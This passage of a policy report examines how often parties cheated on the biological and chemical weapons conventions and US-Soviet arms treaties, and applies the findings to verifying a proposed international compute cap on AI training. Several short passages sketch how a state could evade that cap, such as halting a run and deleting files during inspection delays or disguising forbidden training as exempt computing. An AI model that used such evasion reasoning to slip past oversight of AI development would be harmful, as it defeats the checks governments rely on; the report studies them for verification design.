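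How long detection took depends on how much certainty one requires. The Soviet Union was in breach from March 1975. Other governments had serious suspicions by 1980, after five years, and the United States formally reported Soviet non-compliance in January 1984, after nearly nine. Other governments did not get an insider's account until 1989, after more than 14 years, or an admission until 17 years after the breach began. The 14-year figure is the most comparable to those for the NPT cases, where the median was 11 years. The convention contributed nothing to the discovery, which came from an accident, satellites, émigrés and defectors.

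### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

If Soviet leaders believed that the United States had secretly kept its own programme, their violation would look partly like mistaken retaliation, and better reassurance might have prevented it. The U.S. government gave them grounds to believe this. From 1965 the FBI and the U.S. Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After the 1969 renunciation, they used a double agent to claim that the offensive biological programme continued in secret. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

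Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with former officials and scientists, and noted that the Central Committee papers never mention the deception. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made around 1971. Both statements can be true if the deception enlarged the anthrax work but did not affect the decision to have a programme.

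Zilinskas gives distrust a larger role. The scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed had all attended KGB briefings which taught that the Americans were doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of them found this crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being turned over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. A suspicious official could suppose that the work had moved to universities and private companies, and a tour of the former laboratories could not disprove this.

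But Zilinskas also thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme was over. He describes several motives that did not depend on American cheating. The Soviet Union already had weapons institutes and a civilian industry that could serve as cover. Its generals wanted any technology the Americans might one day use, and they believed the overall military balance favoured the United States. Ambitious biologists wanted money for genetics. One of the most influential, Yuri Ovchinnikov, reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon, though the quotation may be apocryphal. Finally, the leadership expected to keep the programme secret. Inspections could have weakened this motive more directly than the others.

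There is good evidence that people in the programme heard that the United States was cheating, but only weak evidence that this belief caused the violation. The documents that could settle the question remain classified in Russia.

### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the UN Security Council made ratification a condition of the Gulf War ceasefire. A state that has signed but not ratified has only the weaker duty to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. Iraq built its biological weapons in the second half of the 1980s, when it was only a signatory, so most of the programme does not count as a violation by a party.

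After becoming a party to the convention, Iraq hid its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors and kept its main production plant by passing it off as a civilian factory. In July 1995 it admitted to offensive work, but it did not admit to having filled weapons until August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors supervised the destruction of the plant in 1996. The ceasefire gave them far-reaching powers that the convention could never have given them. If Iraq counts as having cheated on the convention, its breach began in 1991 and lasted about four years before it was exposed.

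South Africa is a clearer case legally, although its programme was much smaller. It became a party to the convention in 1975, and in 1981 its military began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme that the government described as defensive. The biological side prepared poisons and germs for assassinations, and there is no good evidence that it produced battlefield weapons. The American and British governments protested in 1994, about 13 years after the programme began. Hearings of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, made the details public in 1998.

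### Current accusations

In its 2025 report, the U.S. State Department found that Russia and North Korea were violating the convention and expressed concern about China's and Iran's compliance.

The department says Russia took over the Soviet programme and continued it. Its public evidence includes closed military laboratories, incomplete declarations and the renovation of an institute near Moscow that once worked on weapons. A secretive defensive programme could also explain all of this, and any stronger evidence is classified. Russia denies the charge. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that when the department made similar findings in 2021, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman dismissed that year's whole report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence. Russia has also made its own accusations, and in 2022 it asked the UN Security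 Council to investigate American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. The United States rejected the claims, and the proposal failed.

The department judges that North Korea already had a programme when it joined in 1987 and kept it. In its only declaration, in 1990, North Korea said it had nothing relevant to report.

The department is concerned about the Chinese military's research on toxins. It also assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China became a party in 1984, so that would mean several years of cheating, but the department has not made a formal finding and says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the programme. China has submitted a declaration every year since 1989, and none has disclosed an offensive programme.

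The concern about Iran is less definite. The department believes that Iran still intends to do offensive research and could use its medical laboratories to produce weapons on demand, but does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered the laboratories to keep that option open. Iran has told other parties that it has carried out only "some defensive studies".

The American list has changed a lot over time. A report covering 2002 and 2003 named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, including Cuba and Syria (Arms Control Association). The 2018 edition covered only Russia, and the 2019 edition brought other countries back (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New Language in the 2019 report*, 2019). These changes probably reflect what the department chose to publish more than how many countries were cheating. The American false alarm over Iraq before the 2003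 invasion also included a claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, but nobody ever found one.

### One member in sixty, one great power in five

The rate of cheating depends on whose claims one accepts. The table treats the Soviet Union and Russia as a single party and counts the 186 states that were members in 2024. The great powers are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of which have been parties since 1984.

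| Cases counted | Parties | Share of all members | Share of great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted or well documented | Soviet Union, South Africa, Iraq | 3 ÷ 186 = 1.6% | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Adding U.S. findings of violation | North Korea | 4 ÷ 186 = 2.2% | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| Adding U.S. concerns | China, Iran | 6 ÷ 186 = 3.2% | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |

Even the highest figure for all members is below the NPT's 4.9%. This is weak evidence that members behaved better, because cheating is harder to detect without inspectors. Most members also never showed any interest in biological weapons.

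The great-power figure is more alarming because an AI agreement would depend on such states. The Soviet Union, which certainly cheated, had helped to write the treaty and went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. The five great powers have been parties for a combined total of about 230 years. One or two defections come to between 0.4% and 0.9% per state per year, close to the range for nuclear-capable members of the NPT. The Soviet breach alone covers 17 of those 230 years, or 7%. If the State Department is right about both Russia and China, breaches cover nearly a quarter of the combined total.

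A yearly rate also doesn't show when the cheating began. The Soviet Union and Iraq were in breach from the day the treaty bound them because they kept programmes they already had. The same is true of North Korea and China if the American assessments are correct. Only South Africa is known to have joined first and started its programme later. The members of the compute cap would all join with advanced AI projects under way, so the riskiest moment may be the beginning, when each government has to decide whether to stop its work or hide it.

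Five states are too few for a precise estimate. Counting China as a second defector would raise the rate from 20% to 40%. Even if the five were a random sample of great powers, with only one defector the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from below 1% to about 70%.

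## The Chemical Weapons Convention: stockpiles destroyed, some weapons kept

Unlike the biological weapons ban, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors. It has been in force since April 1997 and has 193 parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are the only UN members that are not parties. Parties may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and any that had them on joining had to destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

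### Declarations, inspections and an unused power

A state that joins the convention has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, their locations and any plant that has made them since 1946. Inspectors visit the sites and compare what they find with the declaration. Inspectors also stayed at each destruction plant around the clock while it was running, counted the shells going in and took samples to confirm what was in them.

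The convention also covers civilian industry, because many ordinary chemicals can be made into weapons in one or two steps. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of ballpoint ink and can also be turned into mustard gas. A company that uses more than a tonne of it in a year must tell its government, which informs the OPCW. Inspectors may visit a plant that uses more than ten tonnes a year to check that its equipment and records fit the declared purpose. Chlorine is so common that the treaty does not list it, although using it as a weapon is illegal.

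Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but any party may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the accused party has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. Inspectors can arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice. The host may shroud sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms the inspectors enter, but it must let them onto the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

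In the convention's first 28 years, no party asked for a challenge inspection. A country that asks for one takes most of the risk. It may have to reveal how it knew where to look, and the accused country can respond with a challenge of its own. The accused also has up to five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry. That is enough time to move a few litres of nerve agent, though not to dismantle a factory, and a search that finds nothing would seem to clear the suspect. The United States weakened challenge inspections further with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. Governments have preferred to ask questions through diplomats or to invite the OPCW onto their own territory to take samples.

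The compute cap would have the same weakness if it copied this procedure. Five days is too little time to hide a large data centre but plenty to stop a training run and delete the files.

### Seventy-two thousand tonnes, years late

Eight parties declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. South Korea did so on condition of anonymity, and the OPCW calls it only "a State Party" in its documents. Together they declared about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, of which Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. According to the U.S. State Department, the United States finished destroying its stockpile on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. This was the last of the world's declared stockpiles. No other treaty has eliminated a whole declared category of weapons of mass destruction with an international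 body verifying the work.

Destroying the stockpiles took far longer than the treaty allowed. The original deadline was April 2007, and the convention permitted one extension of up to five years, to April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017, more than five years after the extended deadline, and the United States finished more than eleven years after it. A shortage of money was one cause of Russia's delay. In the United States, people living near the depots objected to incinerators, and two plants had to use other methods.

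Both governments clearly breached a central obligation, but the other parties tolerated it. In December 2011 they voted 101 to 1, with only Iran against, to let the late states continue destroying their stockpiles under closer reporting. By the 2012 deadline the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stockpile. Inspectors could monitor the remaining weapons and their destruction, so the delay gave neither country a secret reserve. This kind of delay is a violation but not a defection, and a count that ignored the difference would group the United States with Syria.

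### Libya's second declaration

Libya joined in 2004, soon after it gave up its nuclear programme. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and more than 3,000 empty bombs. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities told the OPCW about a further stock of mustard gas, including several hundred filled artillery shells. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012.

The hidden stock was small compared with the declared one, and nobody has established what Gaddafi wanted it for. An oversight is possible but hard to believe, because filled shells are so different from the empty bombs Libya declared. Inspectors had been visiting Libya for seven years without finding the shells. The last of Libya's declared chemicals left the country by ship in 2016, partly because of fears that Islamic State would seize them.

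### Syria's incomplete declaration

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria had not yet joined the convention, so the attack did not violate it, although the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned Syria from using such weapons. The United States threatened air strikes. *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Arab News, 2026) recounts that Syria agreed, under American and Russian pressure, to join the convention and hand over its stockpile. The convention took effect for Syria on 14 October 2013.

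Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Foreign ships removed the chemicals in 2014, during the civil war, and the OPCW verified that all of them and every declared facility were destroyed. Those chemicals could have killed many people, so the deal achieved a lot even though Assad cheated on it.

Inspectors began to find gaps in Syria's declaration in 2014 and recorded 26 unresolved issues over the following years. By May 2026 they had settled only seven, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), and the other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Because of the circumstances in which Syria joined, the Executive Council had given inspectors the right to visit almost any suspected site without a challenge inspection. But they needed to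 know where to go, they were working in a war zone, and they relied for information on the officials who were deceiving them.

Meanwhile the government kept using chemical weapons. A joint UN-OPCW investigation blamed it for chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. After Russia vetoed the renewal of that investigation, the convention's parties voted in June 2018 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself. The OPCW's new team found "reasonable grounds" to hold the government responsible for three attacks in March 2017, as Al-Bab (2020) reported, and later reached the same conclusion about a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018.

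The public knew about these attacks within hours, but the OPCW took three years to assign blame for the March 2017 attacks and nearly five for Douma. Syria and Russia rejected the findings, and two former OPCW inspectors publicly disputed the evidence on Douma, though the organisation stood by it. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open questions. Syria did neither, and OPCW member states suspended its voting rights in 2021.

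### What turned up after Assad

Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government invited OPCW inspectors in. The OPCW now had information about more than 100 suspected sites besides the 26 that Assad had declared. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of them. Samples from one set of corroded, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. At several sites on the coast and in central Syria, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some were of the type used at Ghouta (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The National (2026) reported that the finds included ingredients for sarin and that Syria had detained 18 people over the old programme.

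The search has been difficult even though Syria has cooperated. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them to the inspectors, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Israel's bombing of known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall also complicated the search. The inspectors had to leave the country in March 2026 because of the war with Iran and returned later that spring. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect the declaration ever to be completely accurate.

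Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 Syrian aerial bombs in August 2026, according to L'Orient Today. *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reported that Syria destroyed the first chemical missile from the old arsenal in November. Russia remains sceptical, and its delegate told the Security Council in June that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was too quick to assign blame, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). An analyst quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* attributes the progress to the new government's interest in sanctions relief and doubts that outside enforcement contributed much. The timing supports this view, because two rounds of American air strikes and the loss of voting rights had not produced a truthful declaration from Assad.

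### Russia and the Novichok poisonings

The OPCW announced in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter in Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret from the 1970s. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle that contained the poison.

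The OPCW confirmed which chemical was used, but had no mandate to say who was responsible. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and in December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin had authorised the attack.

In August 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia and was taken to Berlin. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok, and the OPCW's own tests confirmed a nerve agent of that family. In 2021, 45 countries formally asked Russia for an explanation under the convention. Russia answered within the ten days allowed, but its answers did not satisfy the countries that had asked.

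Russia denies both poisonings and says it has no such programme. Chemical analysis alone cannot disprove this, because laboratories in other countries have made small amounts of Novichoks to study defences, which the convention permits. The case against Russia also rests on its officers' movements and its motive. Together, these are strong evidence that the Russian state had an illegal nerve agent, but the quantities were tiny and do not show whether Russia has a stock for use in war.

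The accusations about the war in Ukraine concern weaker chemicals used on a much larger scale. The United States and several European governments accuse Russian troops of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking and vomiting agent from the First World War. According to a letter from chemical weapons experts reproduced in *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026), almost 14,000 incidents have been reported since 2022. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans its use as a method of warfare. One reason for the ban is that troops under a gas attack can't tell which gas it is and may retaliate with something worse. At Ukraine's request, the OPCW tested samples from the front in 2024 and 2025 and found tear gas, but it did not identify who had used it. Russia denies the allegations and makes similar ones against Ukraine.

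### American findings on other states

The U.S. State Department reports its findings on chemical weapons separately from those on other treaties. In recent years it has judged Russia, Syria, Iran and Burma non-compliant, and in 2025 it added Sudan.

The charges vary in seriousness. The United States says that Burma never declared a chemical weapons programme from the 1980s or destroyed the plant. It says that Iran failed to declare chemical weapons it sent to Libya in 1987, and suspects Iran of more recent work on drugs that incapacitate people. It accuses Sudan's army of using chemical weapons in 2024, during the country's civil war. All three governments deny the charges, and the OPCW has not confirmed any of them. In November 2024 the United States also raised China's interest in pharmaceutical agents with the other parties to the convention, but it has not found China in violation.

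The United States has never requested a challenge inspection in any of these countries, so the accusations remain untested, though they may be true.

### Few members cheated, but several stockpile holders did

The table counts a state as a defector if it kept or used chemical weapons after the convention bound it. Syria and Libya come first because an international investigation or a successor government confirmed their violations.

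| Cases counted | Share of all parties | Share of the eight that declared stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| Syria, Libya | 2 ÷ 193 = 1.0% | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% |
| Adding Russia | 3 ÷ 193 = 1.6% | 3 ÷ 8 = 38% |
| Adding Burma, Iran and Sudan | 6 ÷ 193 = 3.1% | 3 ÷ 8 = 38% |

The middle row is the most reasonable estimate. Three defections in roughly 5,200 party-years is about 0.06% a year. The eight stockpile holders have been parties for a combined total of only about 200 years, so their rate is 1.5% a year, about 25 times higher. Because there are only eight of these states, the 95% confidence interval for the 38% figure is wide, from about 9% to 76%.

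Eight may also be too few, because parties that had already destroyed their weapons, such as Britain and France, declared old production facilities but no stockpile. Adding every party that declared a facility brings the total to 15, and the same three defectors make up 20% of that. One of the 15 is Japan, whose facility belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995.

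A state's reason for joining seems to affect whether it complies fully. Libya and Syria both joined under heavy outside pressure, and both held something back. Of the other six stockpile holders, only Russia (17%) did so. If the compute cap's members joined because they wanted the limit, 17% might be the better estimate of how many would cheat, though it is based on a single case.

The record looks much better when measured by weight. Libya's hidden stock was a small fraction of what it declared, and a few grams would have been enough for the Russian poisonings. Nobody yet knows how much Syria hid, but the known undeclared weapons are a tiny amount compared with the 72,300 tonnes that states declared. This is a great success for a treaty meant to prevent gas warfare between armies, but a single hidden AI system could matter far more than a few hidden shells.

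### How the hidden weapons came to light

| Breach | Began | Exposed | Lag | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya's filled shells | 2004 | 2011 | 7 years | A new government declared them |
| Syria's false declaration | 2013 | 2014 | About 1 year | Inspectors found discrepancies |
| Syria's hidden munitions | 2013 | 2026 | Over 12 years | A new government gave inspectors access |
| Russia's Novichok | 1997 | 2018 | 20 years | Someone used it |

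The Russian figure holds only if Russia never gave up the Soviet work. If it made the poison later, the lag is shorter. Outsiders also had an early warning, because the Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, before the convention opened for signature. The parties did not add these agents to the treaty's lists until 2019.

Inspectors did very well at verifying the destruction of declared weapons. In Syria, they also recognised a false declaration within about a year, much faster than inspectors usually caught nuclear cheats. But they did not find concealed weapons until governments changed, and they have never found Russia's. Inspectors under an AI agreement may, as in Syria, know for more than a decade that a declaration is false without being able to prove what is missing.

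### An inspectorate short of money

The OPCW is in financial trouble just as Syria has opened up to it. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December while the organisation assessed its situation. It may also have to stop destroying Syria's chemical weapons.

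According to the experts' letter, the United States owes $17 million for 2026, about a fifth of a budget that it had voted for in the previous year. By July, the OPCW's financial advisers were warning that it might have to cancel or postpone routine inspections. Koblentz (2026) argues in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the halt in American funding endangers the effort to find and destroy chemical weapons. Erath, who works at an arms control think tank in Washington, attributes the halt to a general American scepticism about international organisations rather than to any particular quarrel with the OPCW.

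Other countries fund much of the Syrian work through voluntary contributions. Germany pledged another €1.4 million in November (Hadawe, 2026, *Germany pledges €1.4 million to support OPCW work in Syria*). But the OPCW estimated in May that it would need an additional €12.5 million for Syria in 2027.

Late payment breaks the convention's rules but is not a defection, and a party loses its vote only when it owes at least two full years of contributions. Late payment can still do more damage than many paperwork faults, because the missing money reduces inspections in every country. A large contributor to the compute cap's inspectorate could likewise weaken it by paying late, even while keeping all its own training runs under the limit.

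## Arms limits between rival great powers: naval treaties, missile defence, INF and New START

The treaties limiting battleships and missiles each had only a handful of parties, all of which could build the restricted weapons and often wanted to. The parties also watched one another closely. Most members of the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties lacked either the means or the wish to build the banned weapons. The compute cap would likewise depend on two great powers, the United States and China, so it resembles the battleship and missile treaties more closely.

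Washington and Moscow signed eight such treaties between 1972 and 2010, and six of them entered into force. Under those six, each government gathered its own evidence, at first with satellites and other remote sensors and later also through inspections, and decided for itself whether the other was complying. It could raise doubts in a joint commission, but none of the six treaties created an inspectorate like the IAEA or the OPCW.

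Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that the negotiators wanted to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond, and did not expect to catch every violation. When each side has thousands of warheads, a few hidden missiles make little difference. The compute cap might not have the same margin for small violations.

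The United States and China have never had a bilateral treaty of this kind. The first Trump administration invited China into nuclear arms control, but China declined because it had far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). China's arsenal has grown since then, and Perry World House (2026) doubts that a system designed for two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear "peers". The record therefore covers other pairs of rivals, mostly Washington and Moscow.

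### Battleships, cruisers and Japan's exit

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The U.S. Navy gives the ratio between the three largest fleets as 5:5:3. To reach it, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of existing and planned ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000 (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Japan kept ten battleships and battlecruisers and abandoned fourteen that were unfinished or only planned, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*.

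These were real sacrifices, but the powers went on competing in heavy cruisers and submarines, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, closed part of this gap. It allowed the United States, Britain and Japan 52,700 tons of submarines each, and it capped the size of individual destroyers so that nobody could build a larger warship and call it a destroyer. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* notes that France and Italy did not accept these limits.

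Checking a battleship's weight was harder than counting battleships. The best-documented cheat was Germany, which was not a party to the 1922 treaty. The Treaty of Versailles limited its navy after the First World War, and a more generous agreement with Britain replaced those limits in the 1930s. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a sceptic's history of arms control, compares Germany's announced weights with the real ones. The cruiser *Admiral Hipper* was officially 10,000 tons but displaced 14,475, or 45% more. The battleship *Bismarck* was officially 35,000 tons but displaced 41,700, or 19% more.

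British naval officials rejected their own intelligence service's estimates of the *Bismarck*. One of them, who had helped negotiate the agreement with Germany, wrote that the main safeguard "lies in the good faith of the signatories". They accepted the truth only after interrogating the ship's survivors and receiving a Soviet estimate, six years after construction began. Dodge argues that people who negotiate a treaty are reluctant to admit the other side is breaking it, and this case supports the argument well.

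Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union also "bent or broke" the naval limits of 1930 or 1936, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. The essay includes no ship names or tonnages, so the scale of the violations is unclear.

Japan ended the system openly. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the 1922 treaty required, and in January 1936 it walked out of the conference meant to produce a successor. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, this caused little alarm in the United States, where officials expected to win any naval race and the *Los Angeles Times* welcomed the prospect. A race followed and lasted until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

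The remaining powers signed a weaker treaty in 1936. Its "escalator" clauses let them exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did so first (Naval Gazing, 2019). The 1930 treaty also had some flexibility. Diplomatic papers in the Office of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage* show the United States, Britain and Japan discussing in 1936 how to keep extra ships under that treaty's articles. A count of ships above the original limits would therefore include both cheating and lawful exceptions.

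### The ABM Treaty and the radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Its American supporters reasoned that neither side would strike first if it could not stop the other's retaliation. The treaty allowed each side to defend two sites, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each site. Neither side could defend its whole territory or lay the groundwork for doing so.

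A government could make interceptors in secret and deploy them quickly, so the treaty also restricted the large radars that would guide them. These radars take five to seven years to build and are too big to hide from satellites. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country could have tracked incoming missiles overhead and helped to shoot them down. The compute cap would take the same approach by monitoring large data centres rather than software, which is easy to hide.

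In 1979 the Soviet leadership reportedly decided to build an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. According to Koch and colleagues, former Soviet officials later said that a lawful site in the far north stood on permafrost, where construction would have been difficult and expensive. The officials knew that Krasnoyarsk broke the treaty but expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality.

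Construction of the radar probably began in 1981 or 1982, and American intelligence discovered it in July 1983, so detection took only one or two years. Analysts may have missed it at first, even though one of the buildings was to be 270 feet tall, because they had no particular reason to search that part of Siberia.

American agencies all agreed that the radar violated the treaty but disagreed about how much it mattered. Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for directing a nationwide missile defence. The CIA concluded that the radar was mainly for detecting and tracking missiles and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. Podvig and Woolf consider the radar unsuitable for directing interceptors. The CIA's reading also fits the former officials' accounts, so the violation was probably deliberate but of little military value. It was serious because it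 broke one of the treaty's central rules, but it hardly counts as a defection.

The United States raised the matter in the joint commission within months. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Three members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 doubted this explanation. Soviet representatives eventually conceded in the commission that the radar would be poor at tracking satellites.

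After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, his government offered to stop building the radar if the United States stopped work on its new radars in Greenland and Britain. He then offered to remove the equipment if Washington promised to stay in the treaty, and later to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted on complete dismantling. Gorbachev agreed without conditions in September 1989, and a month later his foreign minister called the radar a "clear violation". By February 1993 workers had reduced the receiver building from 19 storeys to five, and Russia had proposed turning what remained into a furniture factory.

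Analysts disagree about what changed Gorbachev's mind. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence and his wish for better relations with the West. Podvig and Woolf stress that he wanted new arms treaties, which the U.S. Senate might have rejected while the radar stood. Dodge attributes the admission to political change in Moscow and thinks American pressure had little to do with it.

American pressure was inconsistent. In March 1987 President Reagan declared that compliance with existing agreements was essential for any new one, but he signed a new treaty nine months later. The United States also took no measures aimed specifically at the radar. Still, Gorbachev spent more than four years in office trying to save some part of it, so a new Soviet leader was not enough by itself to settle the issue. By refusing a compromise, the United States kept the issue open until Gorbachev had a strong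 reason to settle it.

The ABM Treaty lasted another 13 years. The United States withdrew lawfully, giving six months' notice in December 2001, because it wanted to build defences against small missile attacks from countries such as North Korea. Russia had refused to set the treaty aside but was willing to discuss changes that would allow more testing. Koch and colleagues find no connection between the withdrawal and the Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk, which the United States had complained about.

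### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in force from June 1988, banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846, and both had finished by May 1991. Inspectors visited missile bases and storage sites and monitored the gates of one missile factory in each country. Their right to inspect ended in 2001, and each side then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

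Russia began flight tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008, according to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a review of American findings by the then U.S. assistant secretary of state for international security. The United States first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013, so detection took up to five years. It publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014. American intelligence may have had suspicions earlier, but the State Department stated in each of its public reports for 2010 to 2013 that no INF issues had come up, so the absence of reported issues seems to be weak evidence that nobody is cheating.

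A loophole in the treaty helped to disguise the missile. The treaty covered only missiles launched from land, so Russia could lawfully test a naval or air-launched missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher on the ground. American officials say that Russia tested the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and over shorter distances from the truck-mounted launcher it later deployed. Each test might have been legal on its own, but if both involved the same missile, the missile was illegal.

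Russia denies that it tested the 9M729 missile to a forbidden range. The United States shared its evidence with some NATO allies, which agreed with the accusation, but never released it to Russia or the public. Even so, Podvig, a Russian arms control specialist, and Woolf think the evidence was probably convincing. A similar dispute could arise under the compute cap if it exempted some kinds of computing, because a forbidden training run might look like a permitted one.

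By American accounts, Russia began deploying the missile in late 2016 and eventually armed several battalions with it. The military effect was smaller than this suggests, since Russia could lawfully reach many of the same targets with missiles launched from ships and aircraft. But the treaty was meant to eliminate a whole class of land-based missiles, so if those accounts are right, Russia defected by fielding such missiles again.

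The American response was slow. The joint commission did not discuss the missile until late 2016, more than three years after the first complaint. Washington did not publicly identify it as the 9M729 until late 2017, and did not explain how it broke the treaty until November 2018. Podvig and Woolf believe this secrecy made a settlement harder because the two sides never agreed on the basic facts, whereas they had in the Krasnoyarsk case. The Obama administration also wanted Russia to admit the violation before the two sides discussed a remedy, but Russian leaders would not admit it. In 2017 the Trump administration began research on a similar American missile. It gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

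By 2004, according to Ford, Russia openly wanted to end or change the treaty, and in 2007 it said it might withdraw, but it never did. Withdrawal would have freed the United States to build the same missiles, whereas a secret violation kept the United States bound for 11 years after the first test. That would have been a good reason to cheat rather than withdraw, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether it was the actual one. A party to the compute cap would face the same choice. Its rivals could resume training above the limit if it left openly, but they would stay bound if it cheated and they failed to notice.

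### START: a possible violation settled with red paint

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), in force from 1994 to 2009, limited each side's long-range nuclear weapons to 6,000 warheads, under somewhat generous counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Both sides completed the required cuts by December 2001. The treaty provided for inspections, data exchanges and regular notifications.

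In the 2000s Russia had to retire old missiles that carried several warheads each, but the only long-range land-based missile it was producing, the Topol-M, carried just one. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile, or evading that rule by giving a slightly altered missile a new name. In 2007 Russia tested what was essentially a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

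Podvig and Woolf think this would normally have been a violation, and arguably an important one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have had. The United States chose not to object, and the two governments agreed instead that Russia would mark the new launchers with paint and attach a red box to each missile's container so that inspectors could tell the RS-24 from the Topol-M.

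The RS-24 was probably more useful to the Russian military than the Krasnoyarsk radar was to the Soviet one, but only the radar appears in American counts of violations. One difference is that Russia presented the missile to the joint commission and never tried to hide it. The other is that Washington wanted to avoid a quarrel in 2007, whereas in 1983 the Reagan administration was defending its own controversial missile defence programme and could use evidence of Soviet cheating. A count of violations therefore depends partly on which ones governments decide to pursue.

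The Moscow Treaty of 2002 overlapped with START. It required each side to reduce its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, but it had no inspections and did not define which warheads counted. President George W. Bush had already planned to cut the American arsenal to that level. Compliance with such a treaty is weak evidence of how governments behave when a limit constrains them.

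### New START: the inspections stop before the limits do

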